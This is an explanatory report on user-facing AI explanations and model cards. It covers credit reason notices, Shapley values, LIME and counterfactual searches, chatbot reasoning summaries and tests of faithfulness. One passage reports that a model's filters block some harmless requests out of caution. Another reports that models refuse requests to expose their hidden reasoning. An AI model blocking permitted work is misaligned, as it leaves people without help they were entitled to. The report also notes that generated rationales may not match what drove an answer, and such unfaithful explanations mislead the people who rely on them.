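# User-facing explanations and internal model cards as tools for trust, debugging and regulatory defence

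## What these documents are and what they are for

Organisations that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) produce two main kinds of document to show other people how their systems work. An explanation is a statement of why a system produced a particular output, such as a bank's reasons for turning down a loan application. A model card is a structured record of a whole model, covering its purpose, data, test results and limits. Explanations go to people who use a system or are assessed by it, while model cards and similar records go mostly to colleagues, business customers and regulators.

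A model here is a program that turns inputs (an applicant's income, a photograph, a typed question) into an output (a score, a label, a paragraph of text). In machine learning, the program's rules come from patterns in past data rather than from a programmer, which is much of the reason people need documents about them. Organisations hope these documents will help people trust the system, help find its faults (debugging), and give them something to show when a regulator or a court asks whether they behaved properly. The same document can do one of these jobs well and another badly.

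### Who writes them and who reads them

For a credit model, the developer is the software company that builds it, and the deployer is a bank that licenses it and runs it on loan applications. The user is the loan officer who sees the score. The applicant is the affected person, meaning someone about whom a system makes or informs a decision, whether or not they use it themselves. Internal reviewers at the bank test and monitor the model, work that banks call model risk management, and regulators generally expect these reviewers to be independent of the people who built the model. The regulator supervises the bank and may want to see its records. These roles can overlap. Someone who asks a chatbot about a medical symptom is both user and affected person, and a lender that trains its own model is both developer and deployer.

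The gap between developer and deployer matters because deployers may not fully understand the models they use. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio et al., 2025), a paper from the Financial Stability Institute at the Bank for International Settlements, cites a UK survey in which half of the respondents had only a partial understanding of the AI technologies they used, because the models came from third parties. A bank in that position has to explain a model's output to its customers without being able to fully inspect the model, and it may have to rely mostly on the developer's documentation.

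The main documents, with the reader each one chiefly serves, are these:

| Document | Main reader | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of reasons | Affected person | One decision, usually an unwelcome one |
| In-product explanation | User | One output, on the screen beside it |
| Datasheet for a dataset | Developers choosing data | Where a dataset came from, what is in it, what it suits |
| Model card | Developers, deployers, internal reviewers | One trained model |
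| System card | Deployers, researchers, the public | A whole product or frontier model, with its safeguards and safety tests |
| Technical documentation | Regulator | The fuller file that a law requires the developer to keep |

Two current products illustrate the difference between a model and a system. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes both as the same large language model, a program that generates text after training on vast amounts of it. Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. A record of the model alone would be identical for both products, so customers could not learn from it which requests each one blocks. For this reason, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous version covers both configurations. In it, the company admits that Fable's filters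 will continue to block some harmless requests out of caution.

Could one document serve everyone? The inventors of the model card rather hoped so. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed a record of one to two pages, and their list of readers ran from machine-learning engineers through policymakers to "impacted individuals", who might use the card to pursue remedies. Later experience is against them. Winecoff and Bogen (2024), in *Improving Governance Outcomes Through AI Documentation*, reviewed 37 proposed documentation methods and 21 empirical studies for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group, and concluded that no single form meets the needs of all readers equally. Their examples are persuasive. The technical reports on the language models Llama 2 and GPT-4 can run past 50 pages of dense prose, which suits researchers and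 hardly anyone else, and a file that satisfies a regulator will probably lack the practical detail that a deployer needs to build the model into its own software. Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, come to the same view from corporate reporting: some readers care about the model, some about the system and some about the company. (Wallace works for Partnership on AI, which publishes disclosure recommendations, and Allison-Hope consults for it.)

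Winecoff and Bogen also separate documentation from transparency. A company can keep a complete internal file that no outsider sees, and it can publish a polished card that omits the most relevant things in that file. Whether a company has published a card is therefore weak evidence of what it knows.

### Where they came from

Reason notices began in American credit law. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 gave consumers access to the files that credit bureaus held on them, but it did not at first address how lenders made decisions (Selbst and Barocas, 2018, *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*). The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 did address those decisions. Congress added the duty to give reasons in the *Equal Credit Opportunity Act Amendments of 1976* (1976), which entitle refused applicants to a statement containing the "specific reasons" for the refusal. A statement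 without them is not valid. Lenders had to comply from 23 March 1977, and could either send the reasons unasked or tell applicants that they had the right to request them, according to the Federal Reserve's *Annual Report to Congress on the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* (1977). The resulting letter is called an adverse action notice. The Senate committee behind the amendments expected it to teach applicants where their credit status fell short, and to discourage discrimination because lenders would know that they had to explain themselves. The Federal Reserve (1999) later described both benefits more cautiously, saying that the notice enables "some recipients" to fix credit problems and "may" help detect unlawful discrimination.

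Model cards and datasheets came about four decades later, from researchers, many of them at technology companies. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) borrowed the idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet listing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Mitchell and colleagues extended it from datasets to trained models. Both groups had in mind failures like those of commercial programs that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. These programs were almost perfect on lighter-skinned men but wrong for up to a third of darker-skinned women, and errors of this kind surfaced only after companies had put their systems into use. *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025) reports that each proposal had gathered more than 2,000 citations and that Hugging Face, a platform where developers share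 open models, had adopted the model card.

### One output or the whole model

Specialists use "local" for an explanation of a single decision, such as why a bank refused an applicant, and "global" for an explanation of how the model behaves across all applicants. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues write that customers need local explanations, while developers, validators and regulators worry more about global ones.

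Model cards and user-facing explanations cannot replace each other. *Knowledge Cards* (2026) notes that cards may list the limitations of a system as a whole but do not explain its reasoning on a particular matter. If a model card shows that a credit model errs more often on applicants under 25, a 23-year-old with a refusal letter still cannot tell whether her refusal was an error. She also could not work out the error rate from her letter, or from a hundred like it, without knowing which of the refused applicants would have repaid.

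Selbst and Barocas make a related distinction between accounting for an outcome, which means naming the facts that counted, and describing the logic of a decision, which means giving at least some of the rules by which they counted. US credit law requires the facts, while European data protection law appears to require something closer to the rules. A good deal can go wrong when an explanation gives the facts without the rules, as an example below will show.

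Models also differ in how easily people can read them. A decision tree is a chain of if-then questions, and anyone can follow an application through it. A traditional credit scorecard is nearly as plain, since it gives points for each fact about the applicant, adds them up and compares the total with a pass mark. A deep neural network computes its output from thousands of numerical settings, or billions in a language model, which interact in non-linear ways, so no one can trace the result back to a rule. A language model can also give different answers to the same question, because the program draws each next word at random from among the likely candidates.

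For models like these, organisations turn to post hoc explanations, which a separate method computes after the model has produced its output. Some methods, of which Shapley values are the best known, assign each input a share of the output. Others produce a counterfactual, which describes a change in the inputs that would have changed the decision, such as "you would have got the loan if your income had been £45,000 instead of £30,000". Any post hoc explanation can be plausible but wrong, a risk that a readable model does not carry.

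Even a readable model doesn't settle which reasons a lender should give for a rejection. Selbst and Barocas retell a hypothetical from the legal scholar Winnie Taylor, who wrote shortly after the credit law passed. A scorecard has eight factors, and an applicant falls one point short. An improvement in any of the eight would have changed the result, so all eight are equally true reasons, and a lender that lists only a few in the letter has to choose among them. The Federal Reserve's official commentary discourages listing more than four, on the ground that a longer list is unlikely to help.

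The terms "explainability" and "interpretability" are used inconsistently. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues use "explainability" for the question of why a model produced an output and "interpretability" for the question of how it got there. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, reverses these definitions. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues acknowledge the conflict in a footnote, and NIST is now revising the framework. In lending, according to *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning*, "interpretable" usually describes a model that is transparent by design, and "explanation" often means a summary from a post hoc process.

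A rule that demands "explainability" might require a bank to give a customer reasons or to show an examiner the mechanism, depending on which definition the bank uses. It is simpler to avoid both "explainability" and "interpretability". A readable model is one that a person can follow from input to output. An explanation is a statement of why the model produced a particular output, whether it comes from reading the model or from a post hoc method. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what actually drove the output.

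### Three purposes and their tests

Trust is the purpose that companies mention most readily and the easiest to measure badly. The proper test is appropriate reliance, which means that people follow the output when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Measuring confidence is not enough. According to NIST's framework, transparency "increases confidence in the AI system" by promoting understanding, but a transparent system is not necessarily accurate, secure or fair. If it is none of these, a document that raises confidence in it has done harm. For appropriate reliance, an explanation has to be both understandable and true, and it can be one without the other. Wiley Connect's *Can AI Explain Itself?*, a law firm's summary of NIST's draft principles on explainable AI, lists the two as separate requirements. An explanation is "meaningful" if its reader can understand it, and "accurate"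 if it correctly reflects the process behind the output.

A document is useful for debugging if it leads an engineer to a fault, even if readers dislike it or find it unclear. With the gender classifiers, for example, an explanation of one misjudged photograph might have pointed to the hair or the lighting, but a table of error rates by skin type and sex, of the kind Mitchell and colleagues wanted in every model card, would have exposed the pattern straight away. Sometimes writing the document reveals a problem before anyone reads it. Gebru and colleagues wanted dataset creators to read through their questions before collecting any data, while they could still change course, and opposed automating the process because that would remove the reflection.

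Regulatory defence is more demanding because an outsider must be able to check the claim. A well-organised card is not enough if its figures are unsupported. Gebru and colleagues acknowledged in their proposal that datasheets "are not intended to serve as verification or proof" of what a dataset contains. To check a claim, an outsider needs something else, such as the underlying data, the test records or access to the model. Selbst and Barocas would add the project's history, including the options the developers considered and dropped, because an outsider can see a model's rules and still be unable to judge whether they are justified.

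A real scorecard from the early years of the credit law, which Taylor described and Selbst and Barocas reproduce, shows how one document can pass and fail at the same time. Applicants received 39 points if they had lived at their present address for less than six months, 30 points for six months to one year and five months, and 27 points for a year and a half to three years and five months. They did not receive 39 points again until they had lived there for seven and a half years.

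Suppose the lender refuses a woman who has lived at her address for a year, and that she would have been approved with the nine missing points. The lender can give the reason as "length of residence", a phrase from the regulation's own sample form. The notice works as a regulatory defence because the reason is true and the official commentary does not require the lender to describe how or why the factor counted against her. An examiner with the scorecard could confirm in a minute that the model scores residence and that she lost points for it.

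The applicant, however, will almost certainly conclude that she has not lived there long enough. If she waits another year to reapply, she will lose three more points. On this scorecard, moving house would have been the quickest way to gain nine points. Yet in 1976 the Senate committee gave short residence as an example of a reason consumers would benefit from.

The notice is no better for debugging, because it doesn't mention that dip in the middle. The scorecard shows the dip, but a reviewer at the bank should want to know whether it reflects a real pattern in how people repaid or an accident of a small sample. To find out, the reviewer would need the data and calculations the lender used to derive the points.

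## How an explanation for a user is produced

To explain a credit model's score to an applicant, a lender has to compare the applicant's record with another record, work out which inputs account for the difference in score, and describe the ones that contribute most. On a points-based scorecard, this takes little more than subtraction. Machine-learning models need a separate method for working out how much each input contributes, and the available methods can give different answers for the same applicant. Chatbots mostly produce explanations the way they produce any other text, without this calculation.

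### Reading reasons off a scorecard

To build a scorecard, developers sort each fact about an applicant into categories, such as bands of credit-limit use, and look at how past borrowers in each category repaid. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) describes the usual method. Each category gets a "weight of evidence", which is the logarithm of the share of defaulters in that category divided by the share of people who repaid in it. If 20% of defaulters had nearly exhausted their credit limits, compared with 5% of people who repaid, the weight is log(20/5), or about 1.39. A regression then fits a multiplier for each fact, which allows for overlap with the other facts. The points on the card are the weight times the multiplier, rescaled so that more points mean less risk.

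Because the points add up, each fact's share of a low score is there to read. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, a paper from the bank Wells Fargo, write the contribution of input k in a model of this kind as

Eₖ = bₖ × (xₖ − rₖ)

where bₖ is the multiplier, xₖ the refused applicant's value and rₖ the value for a reference applicant whom the lender would accept. If the model takes off two points for every $1,000 of debt, and the applicant owes $15,000 more than the reference, debt accounts for 30 points of the gap, whatever else is in either file.

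The lender still has to choose the reference against which an applicant's points are compared. *Comment for 1002.9*, part of the official commentary on the credit rules kept by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, accepts either the average points of applicants who just passed or the average points of all applicants. The two references can produce different letters. Suppose an applicant gets 20 points for credit-limit use and 15 for bank references. Applicants who just passed average 32 and 30, so bank references are the larger shortfall, at 15 points against 12. All applicants average 40 and 33, so credit-limit use is the larger shortfall, at 20 points against 18. Both letters would be accurate. Other methods are acceptable if their results are substantially similar, and *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas,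 Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) notes that it is not clear whether lenders use either of the two methods in the commentary.

### Shapley values

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) notes that lenders have recently extended their automated scoring to more complex machine-learning models. In these models, the effect of one input can depend on the others, so simple subtraction no longer works.

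Take a lender that approves applications at 620 points. A reference applicant scores 700, and the lender has refused someone who scores 580. The two differ in debt, missed payments and length of credit history. To see what each difference does, the lender can start from the reference applicant's record, switch in the refused applicant's values in every combination, and run the model each time:

| Refused applicant's values switched in | Score |
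|---|---|
| None (the reference applicant) | 700 |
| Debt | 670 |
| Missed payments | 658 |
| Short history | 694 |
| Debt and missed payments | 604 |
| Debt and short history | 658 |
| Missed payments and short history | 646 |
| All three (the refused applicant) | 580 |

The number of points lost to debt depends on when debt is switched in. Switching it in first lowers the score by 30, from 700 to 670, while switching it in last lowers it by 66, from 646 to 580. This model deducts much more for debt when the person has also missed payments, so there is no single right figure for debt until someone picks a rule for dividing the combined effect.

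The economist Lloyd Shapley devised the Shapley value in 1953 to divide the gains of a cooperative game among its players. Here it averages each input's effect over every order of the inputs. With three inputs there are six orders. Debt comes first in two of them (−30 each time), second after missed payments in one (−54), second after history in one (−36), and last in two (−66 each time), so its average effect is −47. The same calculation gives −59 for missed payments and −14 for short history. The three numbers add up to −120, the gap between 700 and 580.

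The general formula, for input i among n inputs, is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. In the loan example, v(S) is the score with the refused applicant's values switched in for the inputs in S. The first bracket is the fraction of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i. With three inputs, this fraction is 1/3 when S is empty, 1/6 for each set with one member and 1/3 when S contains both of the others. The second bracket is the change in v from adding i to S.

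A Shapley value is a feature attribution, a number showing how much one input moved the model's output away from a reference value. Many other attributions are possible, and the main argument for this one comes from *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which considers all explanations that add up one number per input and sets three conditions. The numbers must sum to the model's actual output, an absent input must get zero, and if the model changes so that an input counts for at least as much in every combination, its number must not fall. Only Shapley values meet all three. They also handle duplicates sensibly. Sudjianto and Burakov point out that if a file contains the same late-payment record twice, the copy counted first gets the whole attribution and the second gets none, so averaging the two orders splits it equally.

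The proof does not specify what it means for an input to be "absent". The method that Lundberg and Lee named SHAP starts from the model's average prediction and lets an absent input take the range of values it has in the data. Nair and colleagues instead start from a particular acceptable applicant, as in the loan example. This suits a refusal better because the applicant wants to know how she differs from someone who got the loan. They report that lenders commonly choose a reference with values at or near the best possible, and suggest that something like the median would be more reasonable.

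The choice of comparison group can change the main reason given in the letter. Sudjianto and Burakov simulated an applicant who had a recent serious late payment and was using 53% of her available credit. When they compared her with a broad sample of people who had narrowly passed, the late payment contributed most to the gap. Without changing the model or her record, they then compared her with narrow passers whose payment histories were closer to hers. These people used 27% of their credit on average, and her credit use became the leading factor.

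An exact SHAP calculation needs a score for every combination of inputs, which means eight scores for three inputs and more than a million for twenty, so SHAP software samples the combinations or exploits the structure of particular types of model. Many of these shortcuts treat inputs as independent, which can produce impossible records. For example, credit-limit use is the balance divided by the limit, so the three figures become inconsistent if a program changes one and leaves the others alone.

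### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) takes a different route. Its inventors, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, accept that no simple formula will match a complex model everywhere and look for one that matches it near a single case. The software makes thousands of altered copies of the case by removing parts at random, such as words from a document or patches from a photograph. It runs the original model on every copy, and then fits a simple weighted sum to the results, with copies that resemble the original counting for more. The weights in that sum are the explanation. In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

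L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

Here f is the original model, πₓ measures closeness to the case x, L measures how much g disagrees with f near x, and Ω penalises complexity. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues made the penalty infinite above a fixed number of words, so no explanation could list more. In their illustration, a model predicts flu, and the doctor sees that "sneeze" and "headache" counted in favour and "no fatigue" against. On a laptop of the time, explaining a prediction with 5,000 altered copies took under three seconds for a model of 1,000 decision trees, but a large image network needed about ten minutes.

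LIME's explanation depends a good deal on how close a record must be to count as near, as the loan example shows. If all eight combinations in the table count equally, the best-fitting sum gives debt −46.5, missed payments −58.5 and history −13.5. These are almost the Shapley values, but the sum predicts 592 for the refused applicant, who scored 580. If only her own record and those one change away from it count, the fit gives −66, −78 and −24. That is exact for her and her immediate neighbours but predicts 748 for the reference applicant, who scored 700. Lundberg and Lee proved that one set of closeness weights makes LIME reproduce the Shapley values, whereas LIME's inventors had set theirs by rule of thumb. Nair and colleagues warn that LIME will not work for loan refusals when the refused and accepted applicants are so far apart that one straight-line formula fits the model badly. That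 seems right when the aim is to account for the whole gap between them.

Regulators outside banking also mention Shapley values and LIME. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues quote guidance from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors under which an insurer's use of a complex model could be conditional on its also using a tool such as these, with the tool's limits in mind.

### Searching for a counterfactual

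A counterfactual explanation involves no sharing out of points. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed giving people the smallest change to their own data that would have produced the result they wanted. They set this up as a search:

min over x′, max over λ:  λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The applicant's actual record is x, and x′ is an altered version of it. The target y′ is the score she needed, 620 in the loan example, and the first term grows as the altered record's score f(x′) gets further from the target. The second term, d, is the distance between the two records. The software finds the best x′ for a given λ, raises λ to penalise missing the target more heavily, and repeats until the score is close enough. The model stays fixed throughout. Different random starting points can lead to different answers, and Wachter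 and colleagues consider this useful because an applicant may be better off with several options.

"Smallest" has no meaning until someone decides how to compare a dollar of debt with a month of credit history. Wachter and colleagues suggest

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, is how far a typical person in the data lies from the median on input k. If that figure is $4,000 for debt, a cut of $6,000 counts as 1.5 units. Adding up absolute differences, rather than their squares, also tends to leave most inputs unchanged, which makes for a shorter sentence. The formula needs patching for some inputs. If more than half of all applicants have no missed payments, the MAD for missed payments is zero, and the formula divides by it.

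Wachter and colleagues tried the method on a small neural network that predicted first-year law-school grades from college grades, entrance-test scores and race. A plain squared distance gave absurd results, such as proposing a college average of −1.6 for a student who had 3.7. With the distance above, the search left college grades alone and changed the test score, and the software put the result into words: if your test score had been 32.4, "you would have an average predicted score". For the two Black students in the example, the closest change also altered their race to white. This is valuable to an auditor because it exposes the model's use of race, but it is obviously not advice. They add that a counterfactual that leaves race alone does not show that race was irrelevant.

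### What the applicant can act on

For the refused applicant who scored 580, the attribution and the single-change counterfactuals come out like this:

| Input | Shapley value | Score if only this input matched the reference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | −47 | 646 | Approved |
| Missed payments | −59 | 658 | Approved |
| Short history | −14 | 604 | Refused |

The Shapley values divide up the 120-point gap between her score and the reference applicant's. She needed only 40 of those points, and the third column shows which single changes would have supplied them. The Shapley values can't be used in place of that column. Restoring debt gains 66 points, more than its Shapley value of 47, because her other problems make debt lower her score by more than it does on average over the six orders. If the lender's pass mark had been 630, anyone who added 47 to 580 would have wrongly told her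 that dealing with her debt could not be enough.

Changing either debt or missed payments is sufficient here, so no single change is necessary. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) finds something similar for counterfactuals in general. Necessary reasons are short and informative but sometimes do not exist, while sufficient reasons always exist but can be very numerous. Both are usually hard to compute.

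Missed payments have the largest Shapley value, and removing them would raise the applicant's score the most, but she cannot go back and make them on time. She can, however, reduce her debt. The search cannot work this out from the scores, so the lender has to mark which inputs a person can change and in which direction. The useful sentence for her is then the one about debt. The reduction it describes would bring her score to 646, which is well above the pass mark, so a smaller reduction might be enough.

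But that sentence would leave out the factor that counted most against her. Barocas and colleagues describe this as a difference of purpose. They see the "principal reasons" in a US refusal letter as justifying the decision by showing the applicant what dominated it, whether or not she can do anything about it, while a counterfactual is meant to guide her next attempt. They find no natural way to choose between the two, and complain that organisations seldom notice that they are choosing. Sending both would often be better, though every extra explanation reveals a little more of the model.

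Good advice about one input may not be good advice about what to do, because acting on it can change other inputs. Barocas and colleagues give two cases in which a lender suggests a higher income. If the applicant takes a better-paid job, she resets her length of employment, which the model may also score, and she could fail again. If she stays in her job and waits for a raise, her length of employment grows too, so she needs a smaller raise than the explanation suggested. In the loan example, if clearing the debt takes so long that her credit history catches up with the reference applicant's, she will score 658 rather than 646, provided the lender has not replaced the model by then.

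An analyst at the bank may also want to know how much one fact adds to what the rest of the file shows about the risk of default. Sudjianto and Burakov measure this separately. If similar applicants default 10% of the time, and learning about one applicant's credit use raises the estimate to 20%, the odds of default have gone up by a factor of 2.25. Because late payments and recent credit applications already provide much of the same information, credit use can add very little by this measure and still take many points off the applicant's score. Sudjianto and Burakov explicitly say that a reason for refusal has to come from the score, not from this measure.

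### From numbers to reason text

The lender now has to turn a list of signed numbers into a letter. It usually starts by grouping inputs, because a complex model may use several versions of the same fact. Sudjianto and Burakov, for example, treat balance, limit and credit-limit use as a single block because any two determine the third.

Grouping can change the order of the reasons. When the inputs in the loan example are listed separately, missed payments come first, at −59. If the lender added debt and short history together under a heading like "existing credit", the pair would total −61 and come first. If it instead reran the Shapley calculation with the pair as one input, the pair and missed payments would tie at −60. A lender that wants to be fair should therefore fix its groups before it looks at any applicant. How developers prepare the data also matters. *SHAP-based Explanations are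 Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) reports that sorting an input's values into ranges can make the input look more or less important.

Next, the lender drops the inputs that helped the applicant, ranks the rest and decides where to stop. Lenders customarily give at most four reasons, and the CFPB commentary forbids leaving out any factor that was a principal reason. Short history accounts for 14 of the 120 points, about 12%, which may or may not make it a principal reason. Barocas and colleagues note that neither the statute nor the regulation defines the term well, so the cut-off is largely up to the lender.

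Most lenders' software then attaches a stock phrase to each input or group of inputs. The CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002* supplies a sample checklist of 23 reasons plus "other", and a sample letter for scoring systems with the line "The reasons you did not score well compared with other applicants were". For the refused applicant, the natural choices would be "Delinquent past or present credit obligations with others", "Excessive obligations in relation to income" and "Limited credit experience". These phrases leave out the numbers, so she can't see that the first reason counted against her four times as much as the last, or how close she came to passing.

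The second phrase might also be wrong. It is accurate if the model scores debt relative to income, but not if it scores the amount of debt alone. The CFPB warns lenders against ticking the closest reason on the list. A lender that considers only bank references, for instance, should write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references".

A language model can write the text instead. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) gives a prompt for this that contains a description of the data, the three largest SHAP values with a note on which direction is bad, the person's details alongside figures for the people who were accepted, the predicted probability and the decision threshold. The language model then writes a narrative tailored to that person. This should be easier to read than a checklist, and it could include the comparisons that the stock phrases omit. But the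 person's details include protected attributes that the scoring model never used, and the study is about disparities between social groups in the resulting text. A lender that copied the prompt could word its letters differently for two people with the same reasons because of their sex or race. Leaving those attributes out is an obvious precaution, although the language model may still infer them from other details.

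### What chatbots show

A chatbot's input is whatever the user typed, perhaps thousands of words, and its output is a long series of word choices rather than one score. Developers therefore have no short list of inputs to rank and no obvious reference applicant to compare against. Their products rely on other kinds of explanation, mostly text that a language model generates.

The oldest kind of explanation is the rationale on request. A user asks why the chatbot recommended one pension over another, and the model replies by continuing the conversation. Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer, but a later rationale often cannot draw on that text. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* explains that the company's system discards the reasoning after each turn and carries forward only the questions and answers. A rationale written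 in the next turn is therefore a reconstruction from the visible text. Anthropic lets the model reuse its earlier reasoning, at least for businesses that build on its models. Their software can return an encrypted copy with the next message, and Anthropic's server decrypts it for the model. With either system, the rationale may not match what drove the answer.

When a company uses a language model to make assessments, such as scoring job applications, the order of the score and the reasons matters. If the company instructs the model to give the score first, the reasons it then writes cannot have influenced the score. If the reasons come first, they are at least part of the text from which the model produces the score.

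Some products also display a version of the model's reasoning, though developers have become steadily less open about it. According to Amazon's cloud documentation, *Differences in thinking across model versions*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, while the Claude 4 models returned a summary. As of late 2026, Anthropic's *Thinking* states that no setting returns the raw reasoning. A different model writes the summary, and all the latest models, including Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, omit it unless the business building the product requests it. That business pays for the full hidden reasoning whether or not it requests the summary. Asking the chatbot to include its internal reasoning in the answer may not work either, because several of these models can refuse such a request under a category called "reasoning_extraction".

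OpenAI has a similar policy. In mid-2026, its *Reasoning models*, written for GPT-5.5, stated that developers could not see the raw reasoning but could request a summary, though they might have to verify their organisation first. Vercel, a company that relays requests to many models, documents a setting for reasoning summaries in its guide to calling GPT-6 Astra. The exception is gpt-oss, a family of OpenAI models that anyone can download and run. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* describes how to pass on their raw reasoning, and states that the models OpenAI hosts will not offer this for now. OpenAI says it withholds the reasoning for safety, and Anthropic says that summaries prevent misuse. Both probably have commercial reasons too, since competitors could train models on the full text.

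All of this documentation is for businesses that build products on the models, and those businesses decide what their users see. A bank that uses Claude on its help page and keeps the default settings will receive no reasoning to display.

The companies' own samples show how much the value of a summary depends on the question. In Anthropic's example, the user asks for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, and the summary lists three lines of division ending in 21. Anyone can check the arithmetic by hand, so it hardly matters how the model really reached the answer. In OpenAI's example, the user asks for the capital of France. The summary mentions adding "just a hint of that charm" to the reply, but the reply is "The capital of France is Paris." Nobody could verify from outside that the model considered charm at all, and largely the same problem would apply to a summary of why it preferred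 one job candidate to another.

Source citations are easier to check. Typically the product searches the web or a company's files, adds the passages it finds to the model's input, and attaches links to the parts of the answer that draw on them. The user can open a link and see whether the passage supports the claim. However, a citation is weak evidence of how the model produced the claim, because the model might have written the same sentence without the source or passed over a better one.

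A confidence statement can be generated text or a measured probability, and the two look alike on a screen. When a chatbot writes that it is "fairly sure", it generates those words the same way as the rest of the answer. Software can also obtain the probability that the model gave to each word as it wrote. OpenAI's sample response about Paris has a field for these probabilities, though it is empty. The probabilities measure how likely the model was to choose each word, rather than how likely the answer is to be correct. If a correct answer could begin equally well with "Paris" or "The", each may get about half the probability, even though the model would name Paris either way. A credit model's 20% risk of default is easier to interpret, because the bank can later count how many such borrowers fail to repay.

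## How accurately explanations describe the model

An explanation is faithful if it reports what drove the model's output, whether or not the output was right. If a scorecard takes points off people who have lived at their address for a year, a refusal letter that gives that reason is faithful, even if the rule seems odd. A letter that cites high debt may sound sensible, but it is unfaithful if the model never scored debt.

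Readers can't tell how accurately an explanation describes a model just by looking at it. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier on breast cancer records until it was 96% accurate, then trained the same classifier on random labels, which left no real pattern to learn. The SHAP explanations of the two classifiers were hard to tell apart.

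### How researchers test faithfulness

The most common test of an explanation's accuracy is to remove the inputs it lists and measure how much the output changes. In the loan example, the Shapley values rank missed payments first, debt second and short history third. Undoing them one at a time raises the refused applicant's score by 78, 66 and 24 points, which is the same order, so the ranking passes.

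This test may produce an altered record that no real person could have, and the model's score for such a record means little. Another version avoids this by removing the inputs from the data, retraining the model and measuring how much accuracy it loses. But Krishna, Han and colleagues point out in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) that people who rely on explanations often have no access to the model. Retraining also produces a different model. If a file records both 30-day and 60-day late payments and one is removed, the new model can use the other instead, and an input that the old model relied on heavily will look unimportant.

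Researchers can get a firmer answer by building a model, or altering its input, so that they know what causes the output, and then checking whether the explanation includes that cause. For example, if they build a lending model that refuses everyone with more than $20,000 of debt and ignores everything else, any explanation that lists credit history is wrong. However, a method that passes on a model built for the test can still fail on the one a bank uses.

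A readable model can also be used to check explanation methods such as SHAP and LIME. On a points-based scorecard, anyone can calculate each input's exact contribution and compare it with the method's result. However, this tests the methods only on models that are simple enough to understand without them.

### The reference changes the reason

A lender cannot use any of these tests to decide whom to compare the applicant with. The reference applicant in the loan example scored 700 and had a better payment record than the refused applicant. The lender could instead pick a reference applicant who has missed just as many payments as the refused applicant, but has the lower debt and longer history. That person scores 658, still above the pass mark of 620. Switching in the refused applicant's debt lowers the score by 54 points if it comes first (658 to 604) and by 66 if it comes last (646 to 580),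 for an average of 60. Switching in the short history lowers it by 12 if it comes first and by 24 if it comes last, for an average of 18.

| Input | Compared with the 700 reference | Compared with the 658 reference |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | −59 | 0 |
| Debt | −47 | −60 |
| Short history | −14 | −18 |
| Total gap | −120 | −78 |

The first reason in the letter changes from missed payments to debt, and the letter no longer mentions missed payments. Both columns are exact, but one explains why she scored lower than someone with a better payment record, and the other explains why she scored lower than someone who also missed payments but got the loan.

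*Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023), a study for the US non-profit FinRegLab, explains that lenders can compare every refused applicant with the same accepted applicant or choose one to suit each case. A lender that always chose someone with a similar payment history would never give missed payments as a reason for refusal, even to people it would have approved without them.

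The choice of comparison group can also hide the effect of a sensitive trait such as sex. Bordt and colleagues made up a small dataset with two groups, which they suggest picturing as men and women, and explained one person's result twice. When they changed the comparison group from everyone to that person's own group, almost all of the attribution moved from one input to the other. A trait that the person shares with everyone in the comparison group cannot contribute to the difference between that person's result and the group's.

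### When methods disagree

Different explanation methods can give different explanations for the same model and applicant, because they compute different things. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies, and 21 had often encountered such disagreements.

The researchers then measured how much explanation methods disagree by applying six of them to eight models. They used LIME, a version of SHAP and four methods based on gradients, which measure how steeply the output changes as an input changes. The data covered criminal defendants, loan applicants, news articles and photographs. On a neural network that sorted defendants into high and low risk from seven facts, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave negatively correlated rankings for some defendants, meaning that one method tended to rank highly the facts that the other ranked low. Disagreement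 was generally stronger on the loan data, which had 20 inputs. On news articles, where every word is an input, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of the top words. Agreement was higher on photographs, at least when the researchers divided them into regions, with LIME and SHAP sharing 95% of their top regions.

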